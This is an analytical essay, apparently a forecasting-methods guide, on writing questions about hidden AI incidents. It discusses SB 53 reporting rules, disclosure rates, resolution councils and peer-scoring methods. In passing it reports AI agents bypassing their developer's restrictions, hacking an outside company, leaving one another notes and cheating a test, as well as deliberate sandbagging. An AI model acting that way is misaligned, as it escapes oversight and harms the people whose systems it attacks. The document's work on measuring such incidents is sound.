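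A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any developer that has trained one, or started to, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. On the form, developers only have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved their internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports through a confidential portal, which is described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

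The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't get them with a records request. The office and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The act requires the office to send this report to the Legislature and the Governor, but doesn't expressly require it to publish the report or include a count. The report will probably become public, because legislators will have it and the act's exemption from the Public Records Act doesn't mention it. It is unclear from the wording whether the first report is due on 1 January or later in 2027, so a question that closes at the end of January could easily close too early.

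### Why the Hugging Face intrusion didn't count

The state said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The definitions make the state's position easy to understand. The intrusion injured nobody, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialized. The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

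Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, considered each part of the deception category:

- **Deception against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
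- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** This part is arguably met. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, but OpenAI had not designed it to make them deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to satisfy, because an intrusion with limited financial damage is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

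All three parts must hold, so Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. OpenAI's August account of agents leaving one another notes strengthens the case that controls were subverted but does little to connect the intrusion to a catastrophe. Someone could argue that hundreds of agents hacking a company without supervision is how a catastrophic cyberattack would begin. Under the act, the developer makes that judgment first, when it decides whether to file.

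Arnold and Llerena also point out that this gets the order of events wrong. Officials often need the details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or increased the risk, and reports are meant to supply those details. A forecasting site that borrowed the statutory definition would have the same problem, and its staff would have to decide what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means with less information than the state has.

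SB 53 therefore doesn't require developers to report every serious incident. If hackers copied a model's weights, as in the theft the Manifold market is about, and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably have no duty under the act to report it. The act is therefore a weak reason to raise d for that market.

New York and Illinois have similar laws, and Arnold and Llerena report that both define a critical safety incident the same way California does. Changing a question's wording from "reported to California" to "reported to any US state" would therefore do little to make it cover an incident like this one. Adding the three states' counts would be worse, since one incident could appear in all three.

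### Three ways to settle a question

A question about reporting can depend on a confidential report, on the yearly summary or on a public account of a particular incident.

| What the question asks for | Can outsiders settle it? | Link to the latent rate |
|---|---|---|
| A report to the state | Only if someone reveals that it exists | Close for qualifying incidents, if developers find and file them, but hidden from forecasters |
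| A count in the yearly summary | Only if the summary is public and contains a number | Depends on the share of qualifying incidents that developers report and the office reviews |
| A public account of a named incident | Usually | Depends on who knows about the incident and whether they talk |

Only the question about a public account would have resolved Yes for the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the state's reading of the law, OpenAI did not have to report the incident, and the summary includes only reported incidents.

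A question about confidential reports will usually resolve No by default, whatever developers have filed. The same problem arises in Europe, where, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Nobody could have settled a question about whether OpenAI's report on the German wiki had reached the European Commission by the end of August, because the Commission wouldn't say when it arrived.

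The summary count covers incidents that the office reviewed since its previous summary, not incidents that happened in a given year. A report that arrives in late December may not count until the following year. The office must review reports from developers but can choose which reports from the public to review, and that choice could also change the total.

A zero in the first summary would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose reports follow a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is three a year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or 5%, so a zero would make an expected number above three hard to believe. But if developers report only half of the incidents that meet the statutory definition, three expected reports correspond to six expected incidents. The summary would also leave out intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, which fall outside that definition, however many there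 were.

The count could also fall for administrative reasons. SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. If large developers switched to the federal rule, the state's count could drop to nearly zero even if incidents doubled. The reporting duty also excludes models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so reports would fall if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing.

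### Fewer incidents, more reports

Suppose a state widens its reporting rules, and developers respond both by reporting more and by being more careful.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 50 |
| Reporting fraction (r) | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 30 |

Reports rise by 50% while incidents fall by half. A newspaper could truthfully report the increase since the new law, and most readers would conclude that AI had become more dangerous. An analyst who divided the 30 reports by the old reporting fraction of 20% would estimate 150 incidents, three times the true number.

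A reporting law could easily increase disclosure and reduce incidents at the same time, because companies that have to report incidents may have more reason to prevent them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries became less common once operators had to tell investors about their safety records.

To forecast the new count, a forecaster should multiply the old one by the expected change in incidents and by the expected change in r:

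20 × 0.5 × 3 = 30

Someone who foresaw the safety improvement but forgot about the law would forecast 10.

The forecaster often doesn't know whether the law will take effect in time. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the forecaster expects 30 reports, and a 40% chance that it won't, in which case they expect 10. The average is 22, but a count near 22 is fairly unlikely in either case, so the forecast should have two peaks, around 10 and 30. If the site asks only whether there will be more than 20 reports, the right answer is about 58%, because a Poisson count with an average of 30 exceeds 20 about 96% of the time and one with an average of 10 almost never does. The forecaster thinks reports will probably rise, even though they are certain that incidents will halve.

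The same thing happens with yes-or-no questions. If severe incidents fall from an average of 1 a year to 0.5, the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 39%. If r rises from 20% to 60% at the same time, the chance of at least one report rises from 18% to 26%.

Forecasters can spot a change in reporting by looking separately at incidents whose disclosure the new rule hardly affects. Suppose outside victims published 8 of the 20 known incidents before the change and 4 of the 30 after it, while developers' own reports rose from 12 to 26. Victims had no new duty to publish, so the fall from 8 to 4 is a better guide to how the number of incidents changed than the rise in the total, though with numbers this small the fall could be luck. If a state recorded how each incident came to light, forecasters could make this comparison every year.

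AI disclosures in financial filings have increased for reasons other than a change in risk. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. Companies did use more AI over those two years, but the number exposed to a material risk from it probably did not grow sixfold.

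More disclosure can also be less informative. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and their warnings predicted later breaches less well. Incident reports could also become less informative if a strict law led developers to report every odd result as a precaution. In the equation for a disclosure forecast, f would rise towards d, and a report would be weaker evidence that an incident had occurred.

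### California's plans for 2027

California may soon change its incident reporting rules. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a way to shut down dangerous models (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, published two months later, include wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, so SB 53's definitions stay in force until the Legislature acts. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

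OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but now wants the law to go further. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the company's request that the state require developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins. One expert suggested that OpenAI might also want to burden competitors with the cost. Compulsory monitoring would detect incidents that developers now miss, so reports would rise.

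A question about 2027 may therefore cover some months under the old rules and some under new ones. The question writer should say which definition applies if the law changes. Forecasters should put a probability on the change, as in the example with two peaks, instead of extending the 2026 trend.

### How much the developer controls the answer

One company can often decide the outcome of a disclosure question by choosing whether and when to publish, which isn't true of most forecasting questions. If a question closes on 31 December, a developer that wants to avoid a Yes can wait until 2 January to publish. The developer also decides how hard to look for incidents, and SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when it discovers one. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies volunteering information attract more scrutiny than others, so an honest company can look worse than a secretive one.

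Some of a lab's employees will know before anyone else whether it will disclose an incident. If they trade on a prediction market, they should make its price a better forecast of disclosure, but they could make it a worse guide to whether an incident has happened. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance of a theft and a 40% chance that the lab would announce a theft if one happened, so they put the chance of an announcement at 12%. An employee who knows that a theft has taken place and that the executives have decided to keep quiet bets on No, and the price falls to 3%. Outsiders see the price fall and wrongly conclude that a theft has become less likely.

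A prominent forecast might also discourage disclosure. If a market put the chance of a company admitting to a break-in at only 5%, an admission would be a surprise and perhaps a bigger story. Employees who had bet on No would have a small financial reason to argue for delay. This is speculative. Nothing in the public accounts of the 2026 incidents suggests that a forecast affected when they were disclosed, and a play-money market like Manifold's is unlikely to worry a company's lawyers. Larger markets with real money would be more concerning.

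The usual reply is that developers can't keep incidents secret for long, because they risk penalties, their employees can report them and outside victims can go public. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report a critical safety incident. The maximum for one violation is therefore less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. The penalty doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

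A legal duty to disclose can produce little disclosure when its scope is narrow. Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about material risks and can be liable for misleading them. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 18,229 filings with public AI incidents and found 1,901 incidents for which the company involved had filed both before and after. In half of these cases, the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk before the incident and didn't disclose it in its next filing. In only 5% did the company disclose the risk type for the first time after the incident.

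The gaps depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings covered the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned investors about the kind of risk involved before Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the kind of harm Turkish news sites suffered when changes to Google's search algorithms cut their traffic by 60–80%.

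Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to broad risk types, so a general warning about AI errors can count as a match, which makes the companies look fairly forthcoming. Even if any mention of any AI harm had counted, 26% of the incidents would have had no match. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so a question that accepted only a company's own filing would nearly always resolve No. The study doesn't measure r, because every incident in it was already public.

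**Whistleblowers.** SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate, but doesn't mention journalists. The whistleblowers' reports are also exempt from the Public Records Act. The act therefore makes the state more likely to hear of an incident, but it raises the probability of a public account only if the state then discloses it. A leak to the press can make an incident public directly, as one did with OpenAI's 2023 breach.

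The evidence is strongest that outside victims and investigators limit a developer's ability to suppress incidents. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. A developer can't suppress a story that the victim knows first, but this limit doesn't apply to incidents that no outsider notices.

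Investigators can sometimes uncover those incidents. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena around the start of October. On 16 November, the state sued the company under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned of this figure from the lawsuit rather than from an SB 53 summary.

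The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, and set up a framework for disclosing further cases. Outsiders can't yet tell how many of the 80 would meet a given question's criteria, or how many were already public, so they can't use the figure to calculate a reporting fraction. But if the allegation is accurate, a forecaster who counted only incidents in the news would have counted far fewer than OpenAI knew about.

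## Asking about the hidden event itself: panels, private confirmation and peer scoring

A regulator deciding how closely to inspect AI companies needs to know how often their agents get out of control. A forecast of how often the public will hear about it is a poor substitute. In an earlier example, a disclosure forecast of 11.2% was consistent with both a 40% and a 10% chance of a break-in, and a regulator would probably want stricter rules at 40% than at 10%.

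A latent question also directs forecasters' effort to the right subject, because a company's ability to keep an incident secret shouldn't affect the answer. On a disclosure question, someone who understands company lawyers can beat someone who understands AI agents, because predicting secrecy improves a forecaster's score.

An estimate can be useful even if nobody will score it, and governments regularly rely on such estimates. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers to uncheckable questions. It gives the example of expert advice on policy, where nobody sees what would have happened under the option the government rejected.

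The drawback is that nobody can hold the forecaster to account. Working out what you believe takes effort, as Lehmann points out, and a forecaster who gets the same reward for a careless answer has little reason to make that effort. Calibration suffers too. If half of the events to which a forecaster gives 20% happen, the forecaster and the regulator would need a record of many settled questions to find out.

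### A question about shutting down an AI

In *Conditional Trees*, a study by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for questions worth asking about the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) about which earlier events would change their minds about that risk, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

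One of these questions was whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system after it sought power. Manifold's prediction market on it, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting…*, describes it as one of the questions that experts found most informative. The market stood at 66% in May 2025.

McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative a question is by how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of the chance of extinction. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if the event did or didn't happen. A question scores well if the forecaster thinks the event is reasonably likely and would change their estimate a lot. The score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

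Several formulas can express this, and a simple one uses the Brier score. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 10% and the probability of the shutdown at 50%. The forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 15% if the shutdown happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't.

- Before learning the answer, the forecaster expects a Brier score on extinction of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.
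- After learning it, the expected score is 0.5 × (0.15 × 0.85) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.0875.
- The answer removes 0.0025 of the original 0.09, or 2.8%.

The shutdown question scored 1.59% in the study, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting sites. The exact figures don't mean much, because they come from only eight forecasters, some of whose answers were snap judgments.

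The study's short summary of the question mentions only the shutdown, but the full criteria on Manifold require that "credible sources report" the attempt, so the market is about disclosure. If a shutdown has a 40% chance of becoming public and false reports never occur, the forecaster in the example has a 20% chance of seeing a report. A report still raises the extinction estimate to 15%, but silence lowers it only to 8.75%, because a shutdown might have happened in secret. The answer now removes 0.7% of the uncertainty, a quarter of what it removed before.

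The loss is smaller if d is higher. At a d of 90%, the question keeps 82% of its informativeness. A question that runs to 2050 could well have a d that high, since employees have decades to talk and several shutdowns may occur.

The 2.8% is also somewhat hypothetical. It measures what the forecaster would gain from learning whether a shutdown took place, and the forecaster can't gain that if nobody outside the company ever finds out. A disclosure question is less informative in theory, but the forecaster learns the answer. In a related project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, which can't persuade them if the results stay inside a company.

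A looser part of the criteria now matters more. The title says "due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior", but the text requires only that the shutdown come *after* the behaviour, and the list of behaviours includes hacking on the system's own initiative. OpenAI's agents did that in July 2026, and the company later locked away the weights of the model most responsible. If locking away weights counts as disabling a system, the condition was met 24 years early. Even the ordinary retirement of an old model might count if that model had once hacked something on its own initiative.

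### Accepting private confirmation

A question writer can get closer to the hidden event by accepting evidence that the public never sees. Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* is about a leading AI that causes or attempts significant harm although nobody trained it to. Its examples include an assistant that installs hidden software to switch itself back on and a chatbot that blackmails users. An AI that a student deliberately trains to escape from a toy sandbox doesn't count.

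The market's creator will count an incident only if it becomes public, "or I hear about it and I'm legally allowed to use that information". The market price was 89% in July 2025. The break-ins of 2026 seem to meet the criteria on public information alone. If they had stayed secret, they could have counted only through the creator's private knowledge.

It probably wouldn't have mattered much. Most people who know about a hidden incident work for the company and have signed confidentiality agreements, so the legal condition rules out the most likely sources. Private knowledge can also only produce a Yes, because a friend at a lab can tell the creator about one incident but can't establish that no lab has had any. And if the market did resolve on private knowledge, its traders would have to take the creator's word for it. Metaculus, by contrast, advises question writers to leave the person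 who settles a question "little room for discretion".

The other example, *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic…* (2026), is a machine-written question about sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The model must do this without a prompt that tells it to underperform or makes a high score look dangerous. Confirmation must come between February 2026 and the end of 2027 from one of five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI or xAI) or four testing bodies (METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes).

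These organisations can confirm a case publicly or privately, but a private confirmation must be credible and unambiguous. The criteria don't say who should receive it. If no organisation reports a case, the question resolves No.

| Question | Whom outsiders have to trust | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking shutdown | The sources, and whoever decides which are credible | Every report that counts |
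| "Rogue AI" incident | The market's creator | Public incidents, but not what the creator heard |
| Unprompted sandbagging | Nine named organisations, and an unnamed recipient of private messages | Public reports, but not the messages |

Private confirmation helps only with incidents that somebody has detected, and sandbagging is unusually hard to detect. When a model does it well, testers see a low score and have no reason to suspect that the model underperformed on purpose. According to the question's background notes, the UK AI Security Institute had found no unprompted case in more than 2,700 transcripts by December 2025, and detection methods that use only a model's outputs were largely ineffective in its tests.

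If testers notice 20% of cases and publish 60% of those, d is 12%. If the resolver privately learns of half the cases that testers notice but don't publish, d rises only to 16%. The same clause would raise d far more for a question about stolen weights that a lab knows about but won't announce.

A resolver who accepts private evidence could at least let a second, independent person examine it, and publish who confirmed the incident and when. Outsiders would then rely on two people's judgment instead of one person's, and they could compare the ruling with any evidence that came out later.

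### Asking a council what probably happened

A resolution council is a group of people who agree to judge what is probably true from whatever evidence exists by a set date. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* would resolve to a council's best estimate. One is about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. According to the list, China will probably not disclose the figure, so the council would have to estimate it in good faith.

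For hidden incidents, a council that has to answer yes or no may not do much better than an administrator who looks for news reports. In the earlier example, a break-in has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 25% chance of becoming public. Assuming there are no false reports, the chance that a break-in occurred when none has been reported is 0.30/0.90, or 33%. A council that votes for the likelier answer will then say No, as the administrator would.

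The council could resolve the question to 33% instead. On a market, each Yes share would then pay 33 cents on the dollar. On a forecasting site, everyone would receive a weighted mix of the two possible Brier scores, with a third of the weight on the score for Yes:

| Forecast | Score if silence means No | Score if the council says 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The forecaster who gave the chance of a break-in now beats the one who gave the chance of a disclosure.

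Before the council rules, a forecaster should expect it to say 100% a tenth of the time, when there is a disclosure, and 33% the rest of the time. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 33%, or 40%, which is the chance of a break-in. Resolving the question to a probability therefore removes the incentive to predict secrecy.

It does so only if the council starts from the same beliefs as the forecaster. A council that first put the chance of a break-in at 20% would lower it to about 16% after hearing nothing. A forecaster who put the chance at 40%, and knew this about the council, would do best to answer 24%, so the question would be partly about the council's opinions.

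*AI safety forecasting questions* considers using a council to resolve a question about the extinction risk from larger training runs, but suggests this would rather defeat the point, because the council's members might know no more than the forecasters. A council of outside academics would have the same problem judging whether there had been a break-in at OpenAI. It would be much more useful if its members could search the company's logs, because its verdict would then rest on evidence the forecasters didn't have.

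### Reciprocal scoring

If no judge knows more than the forecasters, a site can score the forecasters against one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Have each person predict the median forecast of the other team.
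3. Reward people according to how close they come, using the squared difference.

If one team's forecasts of a hidden break-in are 10%, 15%, 20%, 35% and 60%, the median is 20%. A member of the other team who said 25% has an error of (0.25 − 0.20)² = 0.0025, while one who said 60% has an error of 0.16. The site can pay both without learning whether the break-in happened.

The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to look for the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because it stands out.

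Other answers can stand out too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero to save effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number, only 500 million is stable.

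#### Two experiments

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The third was a control group whose winners were drawn by lot.

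| Group | Median error, standardised (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on the outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Unscored | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The difference between the two scored groups was well within chance, and both clearly beat the control group. On another measure that covered each person's whole range of predictions, not just the middle one, the people scored on the outcome did slightly better.

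The control group's result is the best evidence here that leaving a latent question unscored makes forecasts worse. The experiment is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of known experts rather than those of a group like their own. They could reasonably treat the experts' forecasts as close to the truth, and two teams of equals might behave differently.

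In the other experiment, in the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. In a survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes departed from them, typically by a small amount.

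Nobody can observe what an untried policy would have done, so the agreement couldn't be checked directly. The forecasters also predicted total deaths in 2020. Their median was 280,000, and the reported figure was just under 379,000, close to the 75th percentile of their forecasts. That result wasn't very surprising given their forecasts, but the error shows that two careful teams can agree and be wrong in the same direction.

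### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, can reward people for holding a minority view. Respondents answer a question and predict how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns a good score if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 employees at an AI company anonymously answer the survey question "Did one of our agents break into an outside system last year?" Thirty say yes and 70 say no. People who have heard of a break-in tend to assume that colleagues have too, so those who say yes predict that 25% of the group will say yes, while those who say no predict only 11%.

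The formula combines the predictions with a geometric average, in which numbers are multiplied together instead of added. The group's average prediction is then 14% for yes and 85% for no. The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

- Yes: ln(0.30 / 0.14) = 0.76
- No: ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19

"Yes" scores higher even though most people answered "no". Respondents get a separate score for how well they predicted the split between the two answers, which gives them a reason to predict it carefully.

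In theory, honest answers earn the highest reward if everyone else is honest and people started with similar beliefs. But Lehmann found little direct evidence that the scoring formula works in practice. Most experiments simply told participants that honest answers would maximise their reward, without explaining why. In one experiment, people said they would give 77% of their earnings to charity when no money was at stake, and 47% after hearing this statement, while people making real donations gave 44%. That result shows the effect of the statement rather than the formula, and the statement may be false if other respondents are lying.

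Respondents can also learn to cheat. In a test of peer prediction, a simpler related method, participants soon began coordinating on false answers that paid more, and they were less honest than people who received a flat fee.

### Agreement among people who don't know

Lehmann uses a photograph of a lynx to illustrate a weakness of rewarding respondents for agreeing with each other. Someone who recognises it as an Iberian lynx, but doubts that others will, earns more by writing "lynx", so such a scheme can collect common knowledge at best.

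An engineer who has seen the logs of a hidden break-in is in the same position. If the other team's median is 10%, an honest answer of 100% has an error of 0.81 under reciprocal scoring and an answer of 10% has none, so the one person who knows the truth scores better by withholding it.

Without the engineer, two teams of outsiders may still agree closely, because they have read the same articles and company statements. Their agreement shows that they interpret this evidence alike, but it doesn't verify what is in the logs, just as the overlap between two databases doesn't account for incidents that no newspaper covered. Metaculus has experimented with "self-resolving" questions, in which forecasters are supposed to converge on an answer as information comes to light. If an incident stays hidden, they could converge on No because no information about it ever appears.

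The truth serum does better when insiders take part, since they can score well with an answer that surprises everyone else. But it rewards any answer that is more common than respondents predicted. If the 100 respondents were members of the public, and 30 said yes because they distrust AI companies, the scores could be the same as in the survey of employees.

#### The defenders' reply

Karger and colleagues anticipated the problem of private information and recommended large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.90^50, or 0.5%. A forecaster who knows the fact should therefore expect the other team to know it too, and so has an incentive to use it.

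This answer works well for their example, an obscure article in a foreign language that anyone might come across, but poorly for a server log. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the company has sealed the log completely, and a 20% chance that it has leaked enough for each team member to have a 50% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that all 50 miss it is now 80%.

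Defenders argue more convincingly that peer scoring can be useful without uncovering secrets. Regulators will ask for estimates of hidden incidents anyway, and the usual alternative is to ask experts and hope that they make an effort. Peer scoring can get people to think harder about public evidence, such as security reviews, past breaches and how long earlier incidents stayed hidden. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, and the case for using them that way is fairly strong. Peer scoring can keep forecasters working on questions that nobody can settle, while their record on disclosure questions can show whether their judgment is good.

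#### Settling a few questions at random

Lehmann also mentions a way to keep ordinary scoring. A forecaster who has only a small chance of being scored against the truth should still answer honestly, because multiplying every possible score by the same small number doesn't change which answer is best. For example, researchers forecasting whether ten studies will replicate should answer honestly even if somebody might repeat only one of them.

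The chance that a question is scored must not depend on its answer. With hidden incidents it normally does, because the answer seldom becomes public unless it is Yes. If a site scored only the questions whose answers became public, forecasters would do best to answer close to 100%, as in the conditional market on stolen weights.

A random audit avoids this. A site could publish latent questions about ten companies, and auditors could pick one at random and search its logs. A forecaster who believed that each company had a 40% chance of a break-in would do best to say 40% for all ten. If the auditors would catch only 80% of break-ins, the best answer would fall to 32%, still much closer to 40% than the 10% that scores best when everyone waits for a disclosure.

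## Three published forecasts whose summaries changed the question

Even when a question is clearly about reports or records, forecast publishers may leave that out of the heading. In the three forecasts below, the publishers asked about something they could check later, then summarised the answers as if they had asked about the underlying facts.

### Reported cybercrime losses

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how much money victims would report losing to cybercrime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts of losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025:

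| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the heading above these figures, the institute wrote that experts expect "cybercrime losses" by 2031 to be roughly 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. The 52% comes from dividing $70 billion by $46 billion, which are both forecasts of reported losses. It applies to total losses only if victims report the same share of their losses in both scenarios.

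Suppose they report 15% of it with slow progress and 12% with rapid progress:

- Slow: $46 billion / 0.15 = $307 billion
- Rapid: $70 billion / 0.12 = $583 billion

Total losses would then be 90% higher. If the reported share instead rose from 15% to 20%, they would be only 14% higher.

These shares are invented, but rapid AI progress could plausibly push the real share in either direction. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive losses, and more convincing scams might leave more victims unaware of the fraud. But AI assistants could also make it easier to file a complaint. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received a few thousand complaints a month in its early days, about 25 years ago, and now receives almost 3,000 a day. Those figures alone can't show how much of the growth came from more crime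 and how much from victims learning where to complain.

There is another problem with the 52%. It is the gap between two medians, which can differ from the increase that a typical expert expects. Suppose there were only three experts:

| Expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $70 billion | 133% |
| B | $46 billion | $50 billion | 9% |
| C | $60 billion | $80 billion | 33% |

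The medians are again $46 billion and $70 billion, but nobody expects an increase near 52%, and the median increase is 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in another question in the same survey, about AI's share of all catastrophic risk, by calculating each person's ratio before taking the median.

Anyone who reads the text under the heading will see that the question is about losses reported to the FBI, but a short title can include that qualifier too. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) was about whether losses "reported by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center" would reach $9 billion that year. Reported losses came to $10.3 billion.

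### A share of the panel published as a probability

In LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute then asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

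In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The paper originally presented this as a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario.

But an expected share isn't a probability. Someone can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 95% sure the candidate will win. An expert who is certain progress will be slow might still expect 23% of a divided panel to choose "rapid".

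A panel's verdict on AI progress is also a substitute for the progress itself, much as a news report is a substitute for an incident. Critics of the LEAP report illustrated this with an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This expert sees a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will do so if progress isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

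0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

With d at 90% and f at 20%, this equation for a disclosure forecast gives a result 13 percentage points higher than the expert's own belief about AI.

The institute had asked for a share of panelists, so suppose instead that 90% of them would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 20% would if it weren't. The average share is again 36%, which is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it planned to. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the expert thinks that share is much more likely than 90%. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance could therefore answer 20% or 36%, depending on the scoring rule.

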